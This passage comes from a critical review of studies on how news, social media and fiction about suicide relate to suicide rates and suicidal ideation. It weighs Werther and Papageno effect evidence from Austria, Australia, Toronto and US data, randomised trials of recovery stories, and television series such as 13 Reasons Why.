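| Epidemiological facts | Research and statistics, often with several suicides in one article | +0.14 | 0.12 |
| Expert opinion | Experts, prevention programmes, helplines and corrected myths | +0.13 | 0.10 |

About 72% of the articles covered suicide cases and about 9% covered mastery of crisis. The correlation for mastery of crisis became the main evidence for a Papageno effect, but it is weak. At −0.11, it accounts for about 1% of the variation in the outcome. It also compares these articles with other articles about suicide, after which the rate rose slightly on average, and not with days when newspapers printed nothing on the subject. It is less certain that suicides fell at all after the mastery of crisis articles. With about 43 such articles, the average change of −0.08 is just under two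 standard errors from zero, which is borderline.

Ordinary reports of a suicide were, if anything, followed by smaller rises in suicides than the other articles were, which is hard to explain by a simple Werther effect. Most of these reports were presumably about people few readers had heard of, so the result fits the null result for general reporting in the 2020 meta-analysis.

The coders also recorded no features about coping, although the class is named "mastery of crisis". It is defined mainly by a focus on suicidal thoughts without an attempt, which about 60% of its articles had. One article mentioned that the singer Tom Jones had briefly thought of suicide before his first hit. Readers might well take courage from an article like that, but the study cannot show whether they responded to a story of recovery or to a story in which nobody died. Either way, the result is evidence about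 the choice of stories rather than their framing.

### Experts and helplines

The researchers also tested each feature separately and found no support for most of the guidelines' warnings. Of the 23 features they had listed as harmful, including the measures of language, 18 had no significant association with suicides. These included naming the person, printing a photograph, giving the location, putting the method in the headline, blaming a single cause, and describing the act in detail, which more than a fifth of the articles did. The other five were associated with increases in suicides: public myths about suicide, talk of a suicide "epidemic", several separate suicides in one article, claims that the social problems behind suicide were getting worse, and the language of certainty.

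These features could still be harmful despite the null results. The correlation for mentioning a method in the headline was 0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, so the true value could be as high as 0.14, which is larger than the correlation for any of the four classes.

Of the nine features thought to be protective, only a focus on suicidal thoughts went with a fall in suicides. Expert opinion, a focus on research and details of a support service all went with increases.

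The researchers' explanation is that newspapers mixed expert opinions and statistics with alarming content. For example, an article might quote a psychiatrist to support a claim that suicide was out of control. The alarming content would then do the harm, and the quote would only be a sign that such content was present. The researchers' regression model can test this because it estimates the association for each feature while holding the others constant. The result for expert opinion fits their explanation fairly well, since its coefficient was only 0.03 per 100,000 and far from significant.

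Helpline details may go with more suicides. Their coefficient was 0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.003 to 0.28), which narrowly misses statistical significance but is almost as large as the fall of 0.15 for articles about suicidal thoughts. Expert opinions and helpline details often appeared in the same articles, so the model may not be able to separate them, and some of the rise associated with one could be attributed to the other.

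The figures for the classes also fit poorly with the explanation that alarming content caused the rise in suicides. That explanation predicts a clearly larger rise after articles in the epidemiological facts class, which had 1.4 alarming features on average, than after those in the expert opinion class, which had 0.5, but suicides rose by almost the same amount after both. These averages are also partly circular as evidence, because the researchers counted only the harmful features already associated with increases in the same data.

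Timing could instead explain this. An editor is more likely to call an expert and print a helpline number when a death has shocked the region or several people have died in a short time. Suicides might then rise for the same reasons that prompted the article, or because of other coverage of the same deaths. This seems at least as plausible as the researchers' explanation, and neither is a good reason for newspapers to leave out helpline numbers.

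### How far to trust the correlations

Of the 490 articles, only 26 focused on suicidal thoughts and only 28 gave details of a support service. The researchers tested about 45 features one at a time. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would be expected to appear significant by chance, but 11 were significant. That many significant results would be good evidence that at least some of the associations are real if the articles were independent of one another, but they are not.

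Ten markets account for 477 of the 490 articles, or almost two per market per week over the 26 weeks. Articles from the same market and week share most or all of the same deaths, and the markets overlap. If the 490 articles are equivalent to only 300 independent ones, the correlation for the mastery of crisis class is no longer significant. The correlation for the single feature of suicidal thoughts, −0.15, would remain significant down to the equivalent of about 170. The researchers found no correlation between successive errors in their regression model. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test depends on the order of the articles and does not correct for the deaths they share.

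They also report what looks like a dose-response relationship. The suicide rate changed by an average of 0.22 per 100,000, up or down, where an article circulated widely, and by 0.09 in the rest of the country. But rates fluctuate more in small populations. Austria had about eight million inhabitants, so if an article's main market had one million, the rest of the country had about seven million. Random changes in the rate would then be about 2.6 times as large in the market as elsewhere. The observed ratio is 2.4, so chance could explain the whole difference.

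As in any ecological study, nobody knows whether the people who died had read the articles. Interviews can sometimes link exposure to individual attempts. *The Contagion of Suicidal Behavior* (Gould and Lake, 2013) describes a study of 63 people in Taipei who attempted suicide after a young singer's death. Of these, 43 had seen the coverage, and 37% of those 43 said it had influenced them. Such interviews do not show whether different coverage would have influenced people differently.

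### Australia and American youth clusters

An earlier Australian study used a similar design on a much larger scale. *The relationship between media reporting of suicide and actual suicide in Australia* (Pirkis, Burgess and colleagues, 2006) matched 4,635 newspaper, radio and television items from March 2000 to February 2001 with suicides in the places each item reached. According to Australian Rotary Health's *Media Reporting of Suicide*, suicides increased after about a third of the items. That figure alone is weak evidence that the reports had an effect, because weekly counts vary randomly and a rise after a third of items would not be unusual.

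Increases in suicides were more likely when there were several reports on suicide, when the item was on television, and when it was about a death by suicide rather than an attempt or suicidal thoughts. The Austrian researchers later found much the same for repeated reports on one event and for articles about suicidal thoughts. In the terms used earlier, repetition affects exposure, while choosing to report on a death or on a person who survived is story selection.

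Comparing communities that have all had a suicide removes part of this problem. Gould, Kleinman and colleagues (2014), in *Newspaper coverage of suicide and initiation of suicide clusters in teenagers*, identified 53 suicide clusters among Americans aged 13 to 20 between 1988 and 1996, and examined the newspapers for 48 of them. For nearly every cluster, they chose two comparison communities in the same state where a young person of similar age had died by suicide but no cluster had followed. They read the local newspapers published between the first and second suicides in the cluster, and those published over a period of equal length in the comparison communities.

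Newspapers printed an average of 7.4 stories about suicidal people after the first death in a cluster, compared with 5.1 after suicides that were not part of a cluster. The stories in the cluster communities were more often on the front page and described the person and the act in more detail. Their headlines more often included the word "suicide" or named the method.

The researchers counted only stories that appeared before the second death, so the cluster itself cannot have caused the extra coverage. This is an advantage over the Austrian design. However, the number of stories varied enormously between communities. In a simple comparison of the two averages, which ignores the matching, the difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so the very low p-value that Gould and colleagues report depends heavily on their statistical model.

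The first deaths may also have differed. A well-known student who dies in a public place will attract more and larger headlines than a lesser-known student who dies at home, and the death may also affect more classmates. The coverage would then predict a cluster even if nobody had imitated what they read. Because front-page placement, explicit headlines and detail appeared together, the comparison also cannot show which of them mattered.

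### Toronto

The largest test of the guidelines came from Toronto. Mark Sinyor and others published it in 2018, and Hawley and colleagues later reanalysed the same articles. Sinyor's team collected 6,367 articles from 13 publications between 2011 and 2014 in which suicide was a major focus, along with data on the city's 947 suicides over the same period. They compared the same two weeks as the Austrian researchers and estimated how each feature changed the odds that suicides would rise and, separately, the odds that they would fall.

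| Feature of the article | Number of articles | Suicides rose after | Suicides fell after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that suicide is inevitable | 44 | 26 | 14 |
| Method in the headline | 225 | 115 | 81 |
| Identifies the person as a celebrity | 747 | 367 | 278 |
| Describes the person who died unfavourably | 91 | 32 | 52 |
| Gives a single cause | 941 | 386 | 427 |
| Lists community resources | 123 | 48 | 61 |
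| Describes a crisis with a positive outcome | 85 | 37 | 37 |
| Contains a message of hope | 282 | 119 | 117 |

In the remaining cases, the number of suicides did not change. The first three features went with increases after adjustment for other features. Unfavourable descriptions of the person who died went with a decrease, as did reports of a murder followed by the killer's suicide. Apart from unfavourable descriptions, no feature that the guidelines treat as protective had a significant association with the number of suicides. Neither the Austrian increase after articles with helpline details nor the decrease after articles about suicidal thoughts reappeared.

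These results are less precise than 6,367 articles might suggest. The city had about 4.5 suicides a week, and the publications printed about 30 of these articles a week, so the same few deaths count as the outcome for dozens of articles. The researchers treated each article as a separate observation, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow. For example, articles about a particular method went with much higher odds of a rise in suicides in 2011 and 2012 (odds ratio 2.47), but not in 2013 and 2014 (0.83). A few weeks with unusual numbers of deaths could easily produce this reversal.

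Hawley and colleagues then compared the harmful and protective narratives described earlier, using 2,882 harmful articles and 355 protective ones, which reported no attempt or death. Over the four weeks after publication, suicides rose or levelled off after the harmful articles and declined after the protective ones. Suicides changed little after the remaining 3,130 articles.

This agrees with the Austrian finding, but it is hard to treat as independent support. It uses the same articles and deaths as the first analysis, which found no association for hopeful content, and Hawley and colleagues again counted every article as independent. They were surprised that the apparent harm was greatest in the fourth week, since most studies find it soon after publication, and they acknowledge that this could be chance.

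Season could be another explanation, because protective articles may cluster around awareness campaigns, several of which take place in autumn, when suicides in northern countries tend to decline anyway. The number of protective articles also rose from 54 in 2011 to 130 in 2014, and the analysis did not adjust for other influences on suicide that changed over the same period.

### Posts on Twitter

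Social media provide far more text than newspapers, and researchers can date each post precisely. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Association of 7 million+ tweets featuring suicide-related content with daily calls*, trained a language model to sort 7.15 million American tweets from 2016 to 2018 by content. They then compared each day's mix of content with that day's suicides and calls to the national crisis line. They registered their main hypotheses in advance, which the newspaper studies do not report doing.

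Days with a larger share of tweets about prevention had fewer suicides (p = 0.038). If the estimate is per percentage point, as the published figures suggest, it implies about one fewer death, out of roughly 130 suicides a day in the United States, when that share was one standard deviation above average. The result is fragile, because the researchers tested five categories of content and the association would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. It was also not significant (p = 0.09) when they adjusted only for the total number of tweets.

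Neither of the tweet categories that correspond to the two named effects was significantly associated with suicides. Tweets about suicide cases, which should show a Werther effect, went with slightly fewer deaths if anything. Personal stories of coping, which should show a Papageno effect, made up less than 1% of tweets, and their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as the one for prevention tweets. Coping stories did go with more calls to the crisis line, although almost none of them mentioned it. This could be because such stories encourage people to seek help, or because people share them on days when the subject is in the news for other reasons.

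A smaller study's results were closer to what the theory predicts. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues describe an analysis of tweets by accounts with many followers in Toronto between July 2015 and June 2016. Suicides increased after tweets about deaths, including celebrity suicides, and decreased after tweets about suicidal thoughts and messages of hope. The American study also covered ordinary users' posts, many of which probably had few readers, so it may have missed an effect that depends on a large audience.

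Posts about suicide can also coincide with deaths because the same distress leads to both. *Covariance in diurnal patterns of suicide-related expressions on Twitter* compared the use of a suicide-related word with recorded deaths by hour of the day. The word was most common between 1 and 5 in the morning, and its use rose and fell with suicides among people aged 15 to 44. Among older people, its use was lower at hours when suicides were higher. Many of the younger people may have been most distressed at night, when some posted and others died without having read the posts. Same-day comparisons such as the American one are open to the same objection.

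### Which findings replicate

The table compares the main studies. "More" and "fewer" mean that a feature went with more or fewer suicides, and a dash means there is no comparable result. The results are for single features, before adjustment for other features, except in the column for tweets.

| Feature | Austria | Australia | US youth clusters | Toronto | US tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More or repeated coverage | more | more | more | fewer | more |
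| Front page | no link | – | more | – | – |
| "Suicide" in the headline | no link | – | more | no link | – |
| Method in the headline | no link | – | more | more | – |
| Detailed description of the act | no link | – | more | no link | – |
| Photograph of the person | no link | – | – | no link | – |
| Single cause | no link | – | – | fewer | – |
| Suicidal thoughts without an attempt | fewer | fewer rises than after deaths | – | no link | – |
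| Hope, coping or a positive outcome | – | – | – | no link | no link |
| Helpline, resources or prevention | more | – | – | no link | fewer |
| Expert opinion | more | – | – | – | – |

More coverage is the feature most consistently associated with more suicides, but in Toronto, more articles in the recent past were associated with fewer suicides. The method may explain this, because the researchers counted articles from a period that included the previous week. If a week with many suicides prompted more articles, the next weeks would probably have had fewer deaths anyway, because an unusually high count tends to be followed by a more normal one.

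*How does news coverage of suicide affect suicidal behaviour* (Marzano, Spence and colleagues, 2025), a British study, also supports a link with the volume of coverage but suggests that it is small. It examined seven years of news and 278 suspected suicides at a single location and the places next to it. More reports about the location predicted more deaths there over the next few days, but all the correlations were below 0.3. Much else also affected the number of deaths. There were 54 in 2018, when newspapers and news websites published 151 stories about the location, and 54 again in 2022, when they published 23.

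Marzano and colleagues expected a stronger association for headlines that gave the method or the place, but did not find one. Their data were unlikely to show a difference, because about four in five of the stories about the location had such a headline, and the two sets of stories they compared were nearly the same. In other studies, headlines that gave the method were associated with more suicides in Toronto and in the American clusters, but not in Austria. Together, these findings moderately support the idea that reporting the method does harm.

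Results for particular methods are no more consistent. The Austrian researchers grouped several methods together and found that the group went with more suicides. The Toronto researchers analyzed them separately and found that one went with more suicides, one with fewer and one with neither.

Only a few of these features concern framing, and there is little evidence on them. The strongest association in Toronto was for statements that suicide is inevitable, which present a death as something nobody could have prevented, much as report A does in the footballer example. But this association is based on only 44 articles. Another 47 articles glorified or romanticised suicide, which ought to be at least as harmful, yet suicides fell after 25 of them and rose after only 16. Across both groups, suicides rose after 42 articles and fell after 39. Singling out inevitability as the harmful frame therefore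 means relying on one of two small, conflicting results.

The link between unfavourable portrayals and fewer suicides has somewhat broader support. Gould and Lake report that suicides are less likely to rise after a criminal's suicide, and Sisask and Värnik note that Stack's 2005 review found imitation less often in studies of stories that stressed negative definitions of suicide. In Toronto, however, the unfavourable descriptions included criminality, and readers may identify less with a criminal however a journalist writes about the death, so the difference could come from who died. Even if the wording deterred some readers from suicide, disparaging the dead would hurt their families and might discourage other suicidal people from asking for help.

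Gould and Lake also cite a comparison of newspapers in six countries. National suicide rates were higher where newspapers presented suicide as more acceptable or portrayed the people who died more positively, as in Hungary and Japan. Rates were lower where reports described suicide as abnormal and emphasized its harmful consequences. This is a difference in framing, but six countries are a very small sample, and journalists probably share their society's attitudes, which could affect both the coverage and the suicide rate.

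In the Toronto data, 1,194 articles mentioned alternatives to suicide, such as treatment. Suicides rose after 502 of them and fell after 496. At least 839 of these articles also reported an attempt or a death, because Hawley and colleagues found only 355 articles with any protective content and no suicidal behaviour. Most of the 1,194 were therefore closer to a report of a death that mentions help than to a story of recovery. If mentioning help made such reports much safer, falls should have outnumbered rises. Random variation in weekly deaths could still hide a small benefit, as could a tendency of journalists to mention treatment when a death is especially disturbing.

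## Randomised experiments with suicide-related stories

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign stories to participants at random, so the story people see cannot depend on how disturbing a recent death was or how distressed they already were. A research group in Vienna has run most of the experiments on stories of recovery, usually with the same design. Volunteers fill in the same questionnaire before and after reading an article or watching a video. A control group does the same with material on an unrelated subject, such as flu vaccination or the Austrian boy scouts.

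### What the experiments measure

Deaths by suicide are too rare to be a useful outcome measure in experiments of this size. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, a systematic review, found only one study that reported suicide deaths, and nobody in either of its groups had died by suicide after 12 months. Researchers therefore measure suicidal ideation, attitudes to suicide or the intention to seek help. Some measure only knowledge and the intention to help others. Arendt, Scherr and colleagues did this in *Effects of awareness material on suicide-related knowledge*, a trial of material that corrects myths about suicide.

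Most of the Vienna trials measure suicidal ideation with the Reasons for Living Inventory, or a 23-item part of it, rather than asking people directly how often they think of suicide. The inventory lists reasons for not dying by suicide, such as still having many things to do. People rate how important each reason is to them from 1 to 6, and the researchers reverse the scores so that a higher number means more suicidal ideation. One advantage is that the questions are unlikely to upset anyone.

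The drawback is that the score can change in people who have no suicidal thoughts. In *Effect of Educative Suicide Prevention News Articles Featuring Experts*, Till, Arendt and colleagues (2018) reported that average ideation fell after people read an interview about suicide prevention. But only 11 of the 503 participants who answered a direct question about suicidal thoughts said they were having them. For nearly everyone else, the fall can only mean that they rated their reasons for living as more important. A hopeful article also presents such reasons just before readers rate them, and some readers may give the answers they think the researchers want.

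### The 2022 meta-analysis

In *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (2022), Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues pooled eight trials that compared a story of recovery with unrelated material. Six trials were from Austria and two from Australia, with 2,350 participants in total. The researchers obtained the original data on every participant, which let them analyse the same kinds of people in each trial.

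The main analysis included only participants with some vulnerability to suicide, from the six trials that used personal stories. In three of these trials, that meant people who scored above the median for suicidal ideation at the start. Ideation was lower among those who had read or watched the recovery story, with a standardised mean difference of −0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.04). The standardised mean difference is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

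This effect is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the recovery story would have the lower ideation score about 56 times in 100 (confidence interval 51 to 61), compared with 50 if the story had no effect. On the 23-item questionnaire, it is about the same as rating three or four of the reasons for living one step higher.

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that the result cannot be applied directly to suicidal behaviour, because most people who think about suicide never act on it. They think reducing ideation in a large part of the population would probably prevent some suicides. That seems plausible if the reduction lasts, but there is little evidence that it does.

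| Recovery story | Vulnerable people with results | When measured | Effect on ideation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article about a man who called a crisis line | 51 | Immediately | −0.16 (−0.72 to 0.41) |
| Video of a young woman on her depression and suicidal thoughts | 90 | Immediately | −0.51 (−0.94 to −0.08) |
| Interview with an expert who had once been suicidal | 165 | Immediately | −0.28 (−0.58 to 0.03) |
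| Suicide prevention websites | 79 | After 1 week | −0.14 (−0.67 to 0.40) |
| Article for people with recent suicidal thoughts or an attempt | 21 | After 1 week | −0.42 (−1.38 to 0.53) |
| Television documentary about men and asking for help | 163 | After 4 weeks | −0.02 (−0.33 to 0.29) |

The paper describes the effect as lasting up to four weeks, but only the documentary trial measured ideation that late, and it found practically no effect. The weighted average effect is −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.10) for the three trials that measured ideation immediately and −0.08 (−0.34 to 0.18) for the three that waited a week or more. This difference could be due to chance, and the documentary trial also used a different questionnaire, which asks about suicidal thoughts directly. Still, there is good evidence only for an effect in the first minutes after reading or watching.

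For one trial, the meta-analysis also seems to have used the wrong group's score. It gives an average ideation score of 3.88 for people with a recent suicide attempt who read the recovery story, compared with 4.34 for the control group. *Effects of suicide awareness materials on individuals with recent suicidal ideation* by Niederkrotenthaler and Till (2019), the trial's own report, gives 3.88 as the average for those who read an interview with an expert and 3.07 for those who read the recovery story. Correcting this would make little difference because the group is small. By a rough calculation, the pooled effect would grow from −0.22 to about −0.25, and the average for the later measurements from −0.08 to about −0.15.

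The focus on vulnerable people matters more. The researchers had registered a plan to divide the analysis by vulnerability, but later restricted the main analysis to vulnerable participants. They reasoned, sensibly, that results for this group are the most relevant to prevention, but they had also run the trials themselves and knew that some had found the largest effects in this group. Across all participants in the same six trials, the effect was close to zero, at −0.06 (−0.24 to 0.11). The less vulnerable half presumably did not benefit.

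The other three trials defined vulnerability differently. Two used a recent suicide attempt or symptoms of depression. The trial about the man who called a crisis line did not measure vulnerability beforehand, so the meta-analysis counted people as vulnerable if they identified strongly with the article they had read. The control group had read about residents annoyed by a building project, so the people counted as vulnerable in the two groups may have differed. This trial has little influence on the combined result because it carries less than a tenth of the weight.

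The result on help-seeking was inconclusive. In four trials with 362 vulnerable people, those who saw a recovery story were slightly more willing to seek help (0.14), but the confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.43. Only the documentary trial found a clear increase, and only when all its participants were analysed together. The documentary had three one-hour episodes about masculinity and asking for help. It was much longer than the two-page articles in other trials and dealt directly with what stops men from seeking help.

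Members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis ran all eight of its trials. The team asked two outside researchers to assess the risk of bias, and they rated it low in four trials and moderate in four. Their assessment helps, but replication by an independent group would be more convincing.

### Films and websites

Few experiments have shown people a story that ends in suicide. In one from Vienna, published in 2015, 95 adults each watched one of three Hollywood films about a suicidal character. The character dies by suicide in the first film, recovers but then dies of a heart attack in the second, and recovers and falls in love in the third. The researchers excluded four people whose depression or suicidality scores were too high, and offered everyone counselling afterwards.

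Changes in suicidality did not differ significantly between the films. The researchers then looked separately at viewers whose suicidality had been above the median beforehand. Among those who saw the film that ended in suicide, the average score rose from 97 to 104, a statistically significant increase, but this group had only 11 people. Among the 17 who saw the character die of a heart attack, it rose from 97 to 101, which was not significant. The rise was only slightly larger after the suicide than after the natural death. Viewers who were more suicidal to begin with and also identified with the character who died by suicide had the largest increases, as the identification mechanism would predict.

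The film with the happy ending made viewers more satisfied with their lives but did not reduce suicidality. Later papers nonetheless cite this experiment as evidence of a Papageno effect. The three films also had different plots, actors and music, any of which could have affected the viewers. The researchers wanted future experiments to use films that were identical except for how the crisis ended.

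In *Beneficial and harmful effects of educative suicide prevention websites* (Till, Tran and colleagues, 2017), 161 people, mostly students and their friends, spent ten minutes on one of three suicide prevention websites or on the Austrian boy scouts' site. The prevention sites had no significant overall effect on suicidal ideation. Among people who had scored above the median, the researchers reported a reduction (effect size −0.34) that partly lasted for a week.

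That effect size compares the same people before and after, without subtracting the change in the control group. After a week, average suicidal ideation in the more vulnerable half had fallen by 0.17 points on the six-point scale among those who saw a prevention site and by 0.10 among the controls, who read about scouting. The difference of 0.07 points is a better estimate of the websites' effect, but it could easily be due to chance because only 17 of the more vulnerable participants were in the control group.

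In the less vulnerable half, suicidal ideation had risen slightly, by 0.08 points, a week after they saw a prevention site, while it had fallen by 0.04 in the control group. The prevention sites also lowered people's mood by more than half a standard deviation, but it had recovered a week later. The clearest benefit was greater knowledge about suicide prevention. The share of correct answers rose from 47% to 76% and was still 75% after a week.

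### People who had recently been suicidal

Most trials recruited from the general public, and some turned away people who seemed at risk. Niederkrotenthaler and Till instead accepted only people who had thought about or attempted suicide in the past year. They randomly assigned 266 people to read a woman's account of her own crisis and recovery, an interview with an expert, or an article about a campaign to rebuild a railway. All three articles included a crisis line number.

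A week later, suicide risk was 0.71 points lower on the six-point scale among people who had read the woman's account than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.27). This figure, which would be a very large effect for a two-page article, is misleading because it gives equal weight to people who had attempted suicide in the past year (1.55 points lower) and everyone else (0.13 points higher). People with a recent attempt made up only 19% of the sample. Weighted by group size, the difference is about 0.2 points.

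The result for people with a recent attempt is also weaker than it looks. By chance, those who read the woman's account were less suicidal at the start, averaging 3.7 points compared with 4.4 in the control group, so about half of the later difference existed before anyone read anything. It is encouraging that risk fell by 0.75 points in this group while hardly changing in the control group. But only 16 people with a recent attempt received the woman's account, and 53% of all participants did not answer the questionnaire a week later.

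Suicide risk in the control group rose slightly, by 0.15 points, immediately after reading and was back to its starting level a week later. The researchers suggest that these participants may have been disappointed to get an article about a railway when they had expected something relevant to them. They also could not rule out that the crisis-line box had upset some readers, because two earlier studies suggested that short messages urging people to seek help can have unintended effects. The temporary rise in the control group makes the immediate benefit of the recovery story look larger than it is.

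*Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* reports a trial of a similar article in 172 patients, nearly all of them in hospital. Patients at imminent risk of harming themselves or others did not take part. The researchers matched the gender of the person in the article to the reader's, to encourage identification. A week later, suicidal ideation did not differ between readers of the recovery story and readers of the railway article (difference 0.04 points, 95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.16).

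This average combines opposite results in two groups of patients. Among the 99 with a mood disorder such as depression, ideation was 0.17 points lower after the recovery story than in the control group, while among the 73 with other diagnoses it was 0.24 points higher. The paper is inconsistent about this increase. The abstract reports it immediately after reading, but the table shows it a week later. The discussion describes it as just short of statistical significance, although the one-week result in the table is significant.

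Part of both differences comes from changes in the control groups. Among patients with other diagnoses, ideation rose by 0.12 points after the recovery story and fell by 0.12 after the railway article. There is no obvious reason why the railway article would help these patients, so chance may account for some of the gap. The researchers found no particular diagnosis behind the increase. Even so, this trial had the most seriously ill participants and gives reason for caution about the claim that recovery stories are safe for everyone. The story also lowered patients' mood and made them more willing to call a crisis line, but both changes were gone a week later.

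Researchers have since begun to make recovery stories specifically for people at risk. Harness, Gardner and colleagues (2025) filmed young adults describing how they had overcome a suicidal crisis, then showed the films to others who had thought about suicide in the past month (*A "Papageno" Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults*). This was a pilot without a control group, so it can show whether viewers found the films acceptable but not whether the films reduced suicidal thoughts.

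### Social media posts

Some of the shortest material used in these experiments produced the largest effect. In *Social media influencers and the Papageno effect* (2025), Arendt, Till and colleagues showed people ten posts by an invented influencer who had survived a suicide attempt. The posts combined photographs with short encouraging messages, for example that the reader was loved and that life would soon improve. The control group saw ten posts about boy scouts.

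Average ideation fell from 2.03 to 1.33 on the six-point scale among the 180 people who saw the influencer's posts, and from 1.89 to 1.86 among the 174 in the control group. Afterwards, the two groups differed by about 0.7 standard deviations. This difference is more than ten times the effect that the 2022 meta-analysis found across all participants, although most of its trials used longer and more detailed stories.

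It is hard to believe that ten posts reduced suicidal thoughts this much. Participants rated how important it was to believe that life has a purpose and that one can cope, just after reading posts with much the same message. Their intention to seek help also rose, from 5.07 to 5.92 on a seven-point scale. It rose for every source of help listed, including doctors and religious leaders, although the posts did not explicitly encourage anyone to seek help. A general willingness to give positive answers could explain both results.

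The sample is another reason for doubt. One of the researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts, who may have guessed what the study was meant to show. Of the 1,025 people who opened the first page of the survey, the researchers analysed only the 354 who finished it, so anyone who stopped because the posts upset them would be missing from the results. They measured ideation only once after the posts, immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted even a day.

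### Experiments that change how a story is told

All of these results come from comparing a recovery story with something unrelated to suicide, or one film with a different film. They test whether telling a recovery story helps, which is a question of story selection. The 2022 meta-analysis could not test framing because it excluded any trial whose control group also saw material about suicide. However, three of the Vienna trials included two versions of similar material.

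The cleanest test of framing used two versions of one interview with a prevention expert. In *The impact of educative news articles about suicide prevention*, Till, Tran and Niederkrotenthaler changed only the headlines and the quotations set in large type, so that one version emphasised that suicide is preventable and the other that it is common. The 425 participants read one of these or an unrelated article. The two versions did not differ in their effects, and neither changed suicidal ideation, stigma or the intention to seek help.

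Readers of both versions thought suicide was more common than the control group did. This could be a drawback even of the prevention version, because believing that many people die by suicide could make it seem more normal. The trial did not find that this belief made readers more suicidal.

This null result is only moderately strong evidence against an effect of framing. If the three groups were about equal in size, the trial had roughly an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between the two versions, and a poor chance of detecting a smaller one. The two versions also differed only slightly, since both contained the same expert advice and neither presented suicide as inevitable or as a solution.

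Till, Arendt and colleagues varied more of the text in their trial of expert interviews. Both suicide-related versions contained the same interview about how to cope with suicidal thoughts and help others. In one version, the expert also described having been suicidal as a young adult and getting help from a crisis centre, which added almost 200 words and another large quotation. The researchers expected this version to work better because readers might identify with someone who had been through a crisis.

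Suicidal ideation fell by about 0.1 points after either version and hardly changed in the control group, which had read about influenza. There was no significant difference between the two versions among the 527 participants. In the more vulnerable half, ideation fell by 0.18 points after the personal version and 0.06 after the other. The less vulnerable half showed the opposite pattern, but this difference between the halves was not statistically significant. The personal version also adds a second story to the interview, so the comparison doesn't test framing alone. Still, if the Papageno effect required a personal story of recovery, adding one should have made a visible difference.

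Niederkrotenthaler and Till also compared two narrators in their trial of people who had recently been suicidal. In one article, a woman told her own story. In the other, an expert told an equivalent story about a patient and gave general advice. The researchers reported a benefit only for the woman's account, because only the group that read it differed significantly from the control group. Later papers cite this as a sign that personal stories work best.

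A week after reading, however, the average risk score was 3.54 in the group that read the woman's account and 3.51 in the group that read the expert's, compared with 3.93 in the control group. Risk had fallen by 0.36 points in the first group and 0.27 in the second. Only one of these results was statistically significant, but that does not mean the two differed. The trial gives little reason to think that the narrator mattered, except perhaps for people with a recent attempt, of whom there were very few.

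All three trials varied articles that were already about prevention or recovery. None compared two ways of reporting a death, such as reports A and D in the footballer example. If framing matters mainly when a report makes suicide look like an answer, these trials would have missed its effect. Arendt and colleagues also leave open whether an influencer's story works better if recovery sounds difficult or easy, though they think it plausible that the way a story is told matters.

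Researchers can show volunteers a story that ends in suicide if they screen them beforehand and offer support afterwards, as the film experiment shows. There are ethical objections to giving people a report that might harm them, but a short newspaper item like report A would probably be no more distressing than a feature film, and many newspapers print such items anyway.

Sample size is a bigger practical problem. An experiment would need about 800 readers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between A and D. The difference between two versions of one report may well be smaller than the difference between a recovery story and an article about a railway. Detecting a difference of 0.1 with the same probability would require about 3,100 readers, more than all eight trials in the meta-analysis combined.

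## Songs, television dramas and films

The conditions that prompt news reports of suicide, such as a local cluster or a worsening economy, may also lead to more suicides, which makes the effect of the reports hard to isolate. Songs and fiction largely avoid this problem because writers invent the content and producers set the release date in advance. Writers can also end the same crisis in a death or in a call for help, so researchers can test whether the two endings have opposite effects.

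A fixed release date helps researchers only if they can estimate how many suicides would have occurred without the release. Trailers reach the audience before that date, and other events in the same month may also affect suicides.

### A German series shown twice

In 1981 West German television broadcast *Death of a Student*, a drama in six weekly episodes. A 19-year-old dies by suicide in the first episode, and the rest of the series is about why. The 1981 broadcast was repeated in 1982, and Schmidtke and Häfner (1988), in *The Werther effect after television films*, used the repeat as a natural experiment. They counted suicides by the method shown in the series before, between and after the two broadcasts. If the series prompted imitation, the number should have risen with each broadcast and then fallen back.

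Over periods of up to 70 days after the first episode, suicides by that method rose most among males aged 15 to 19, by up to 175%. The rise was smaller in older groups, and there was none among men over 40 or women over 30. It lasted longest in the groups closest in age to the student. Among males under 30, the two rises closely matched the two audiences in relative size.

This is one of the more persuasive studies of imitation, because a coincidence would have had to happen twice, in the same age groups, and in proportion to the audience. But the 175% figure is the highest of several, and few people that age die by any one method in ten weeks. Some of those who died might otherwise have used another method. Because both broadcasts showed the same episodes, comparing them tests the effect of exposure, not framing.

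Studies of American television films gave mixed results. Gould and Shaffer (1986), in *The impact of suicide in television movies*, studied teenagers in the New York area before and after four films about suicide. Suicide attempts averaged 14 in the two weeks before a broadcast and 22 in the two weeks after, and suicides exceeded the expected number after three of the films. Berman (1988), in *Fictional depiction of suicide in television films and imitation effects*, examined suicides nationwide after three films, two of them also in the New York study. Total suicides did not rise, although there was some sign that people had copied the method in one film.

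### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

On 31 March 2017, Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why*. The series is about Hannah Baker, a 17-year-old who dies by suicide and leaves tapes in which she tells people at her school how they contributed to her death. Suicide prevention organisations objected to the explicit scene of her death, which gave information about the method, and to framing that suggested asking for help is futile. The creators had made the scene explicit because they believed that showing how painful suicide is would deter viewers.

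Netflix did not publish viewing figures for *13 Reasons Why*, so Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, estimated interest in the series from social media. About 870,000 Twitter users mentioned it between April and June, 84% of them for the first time in April, and interest was negligible after June. The researchers therefore compared suicides in those three months with the number expected from monthly data since 1999. Among people aged 10 to 19, there were 94 more suicides than expected, an increase of 13.3% (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 21.1%). The increase was 12.4% among males and 21.7% among females.

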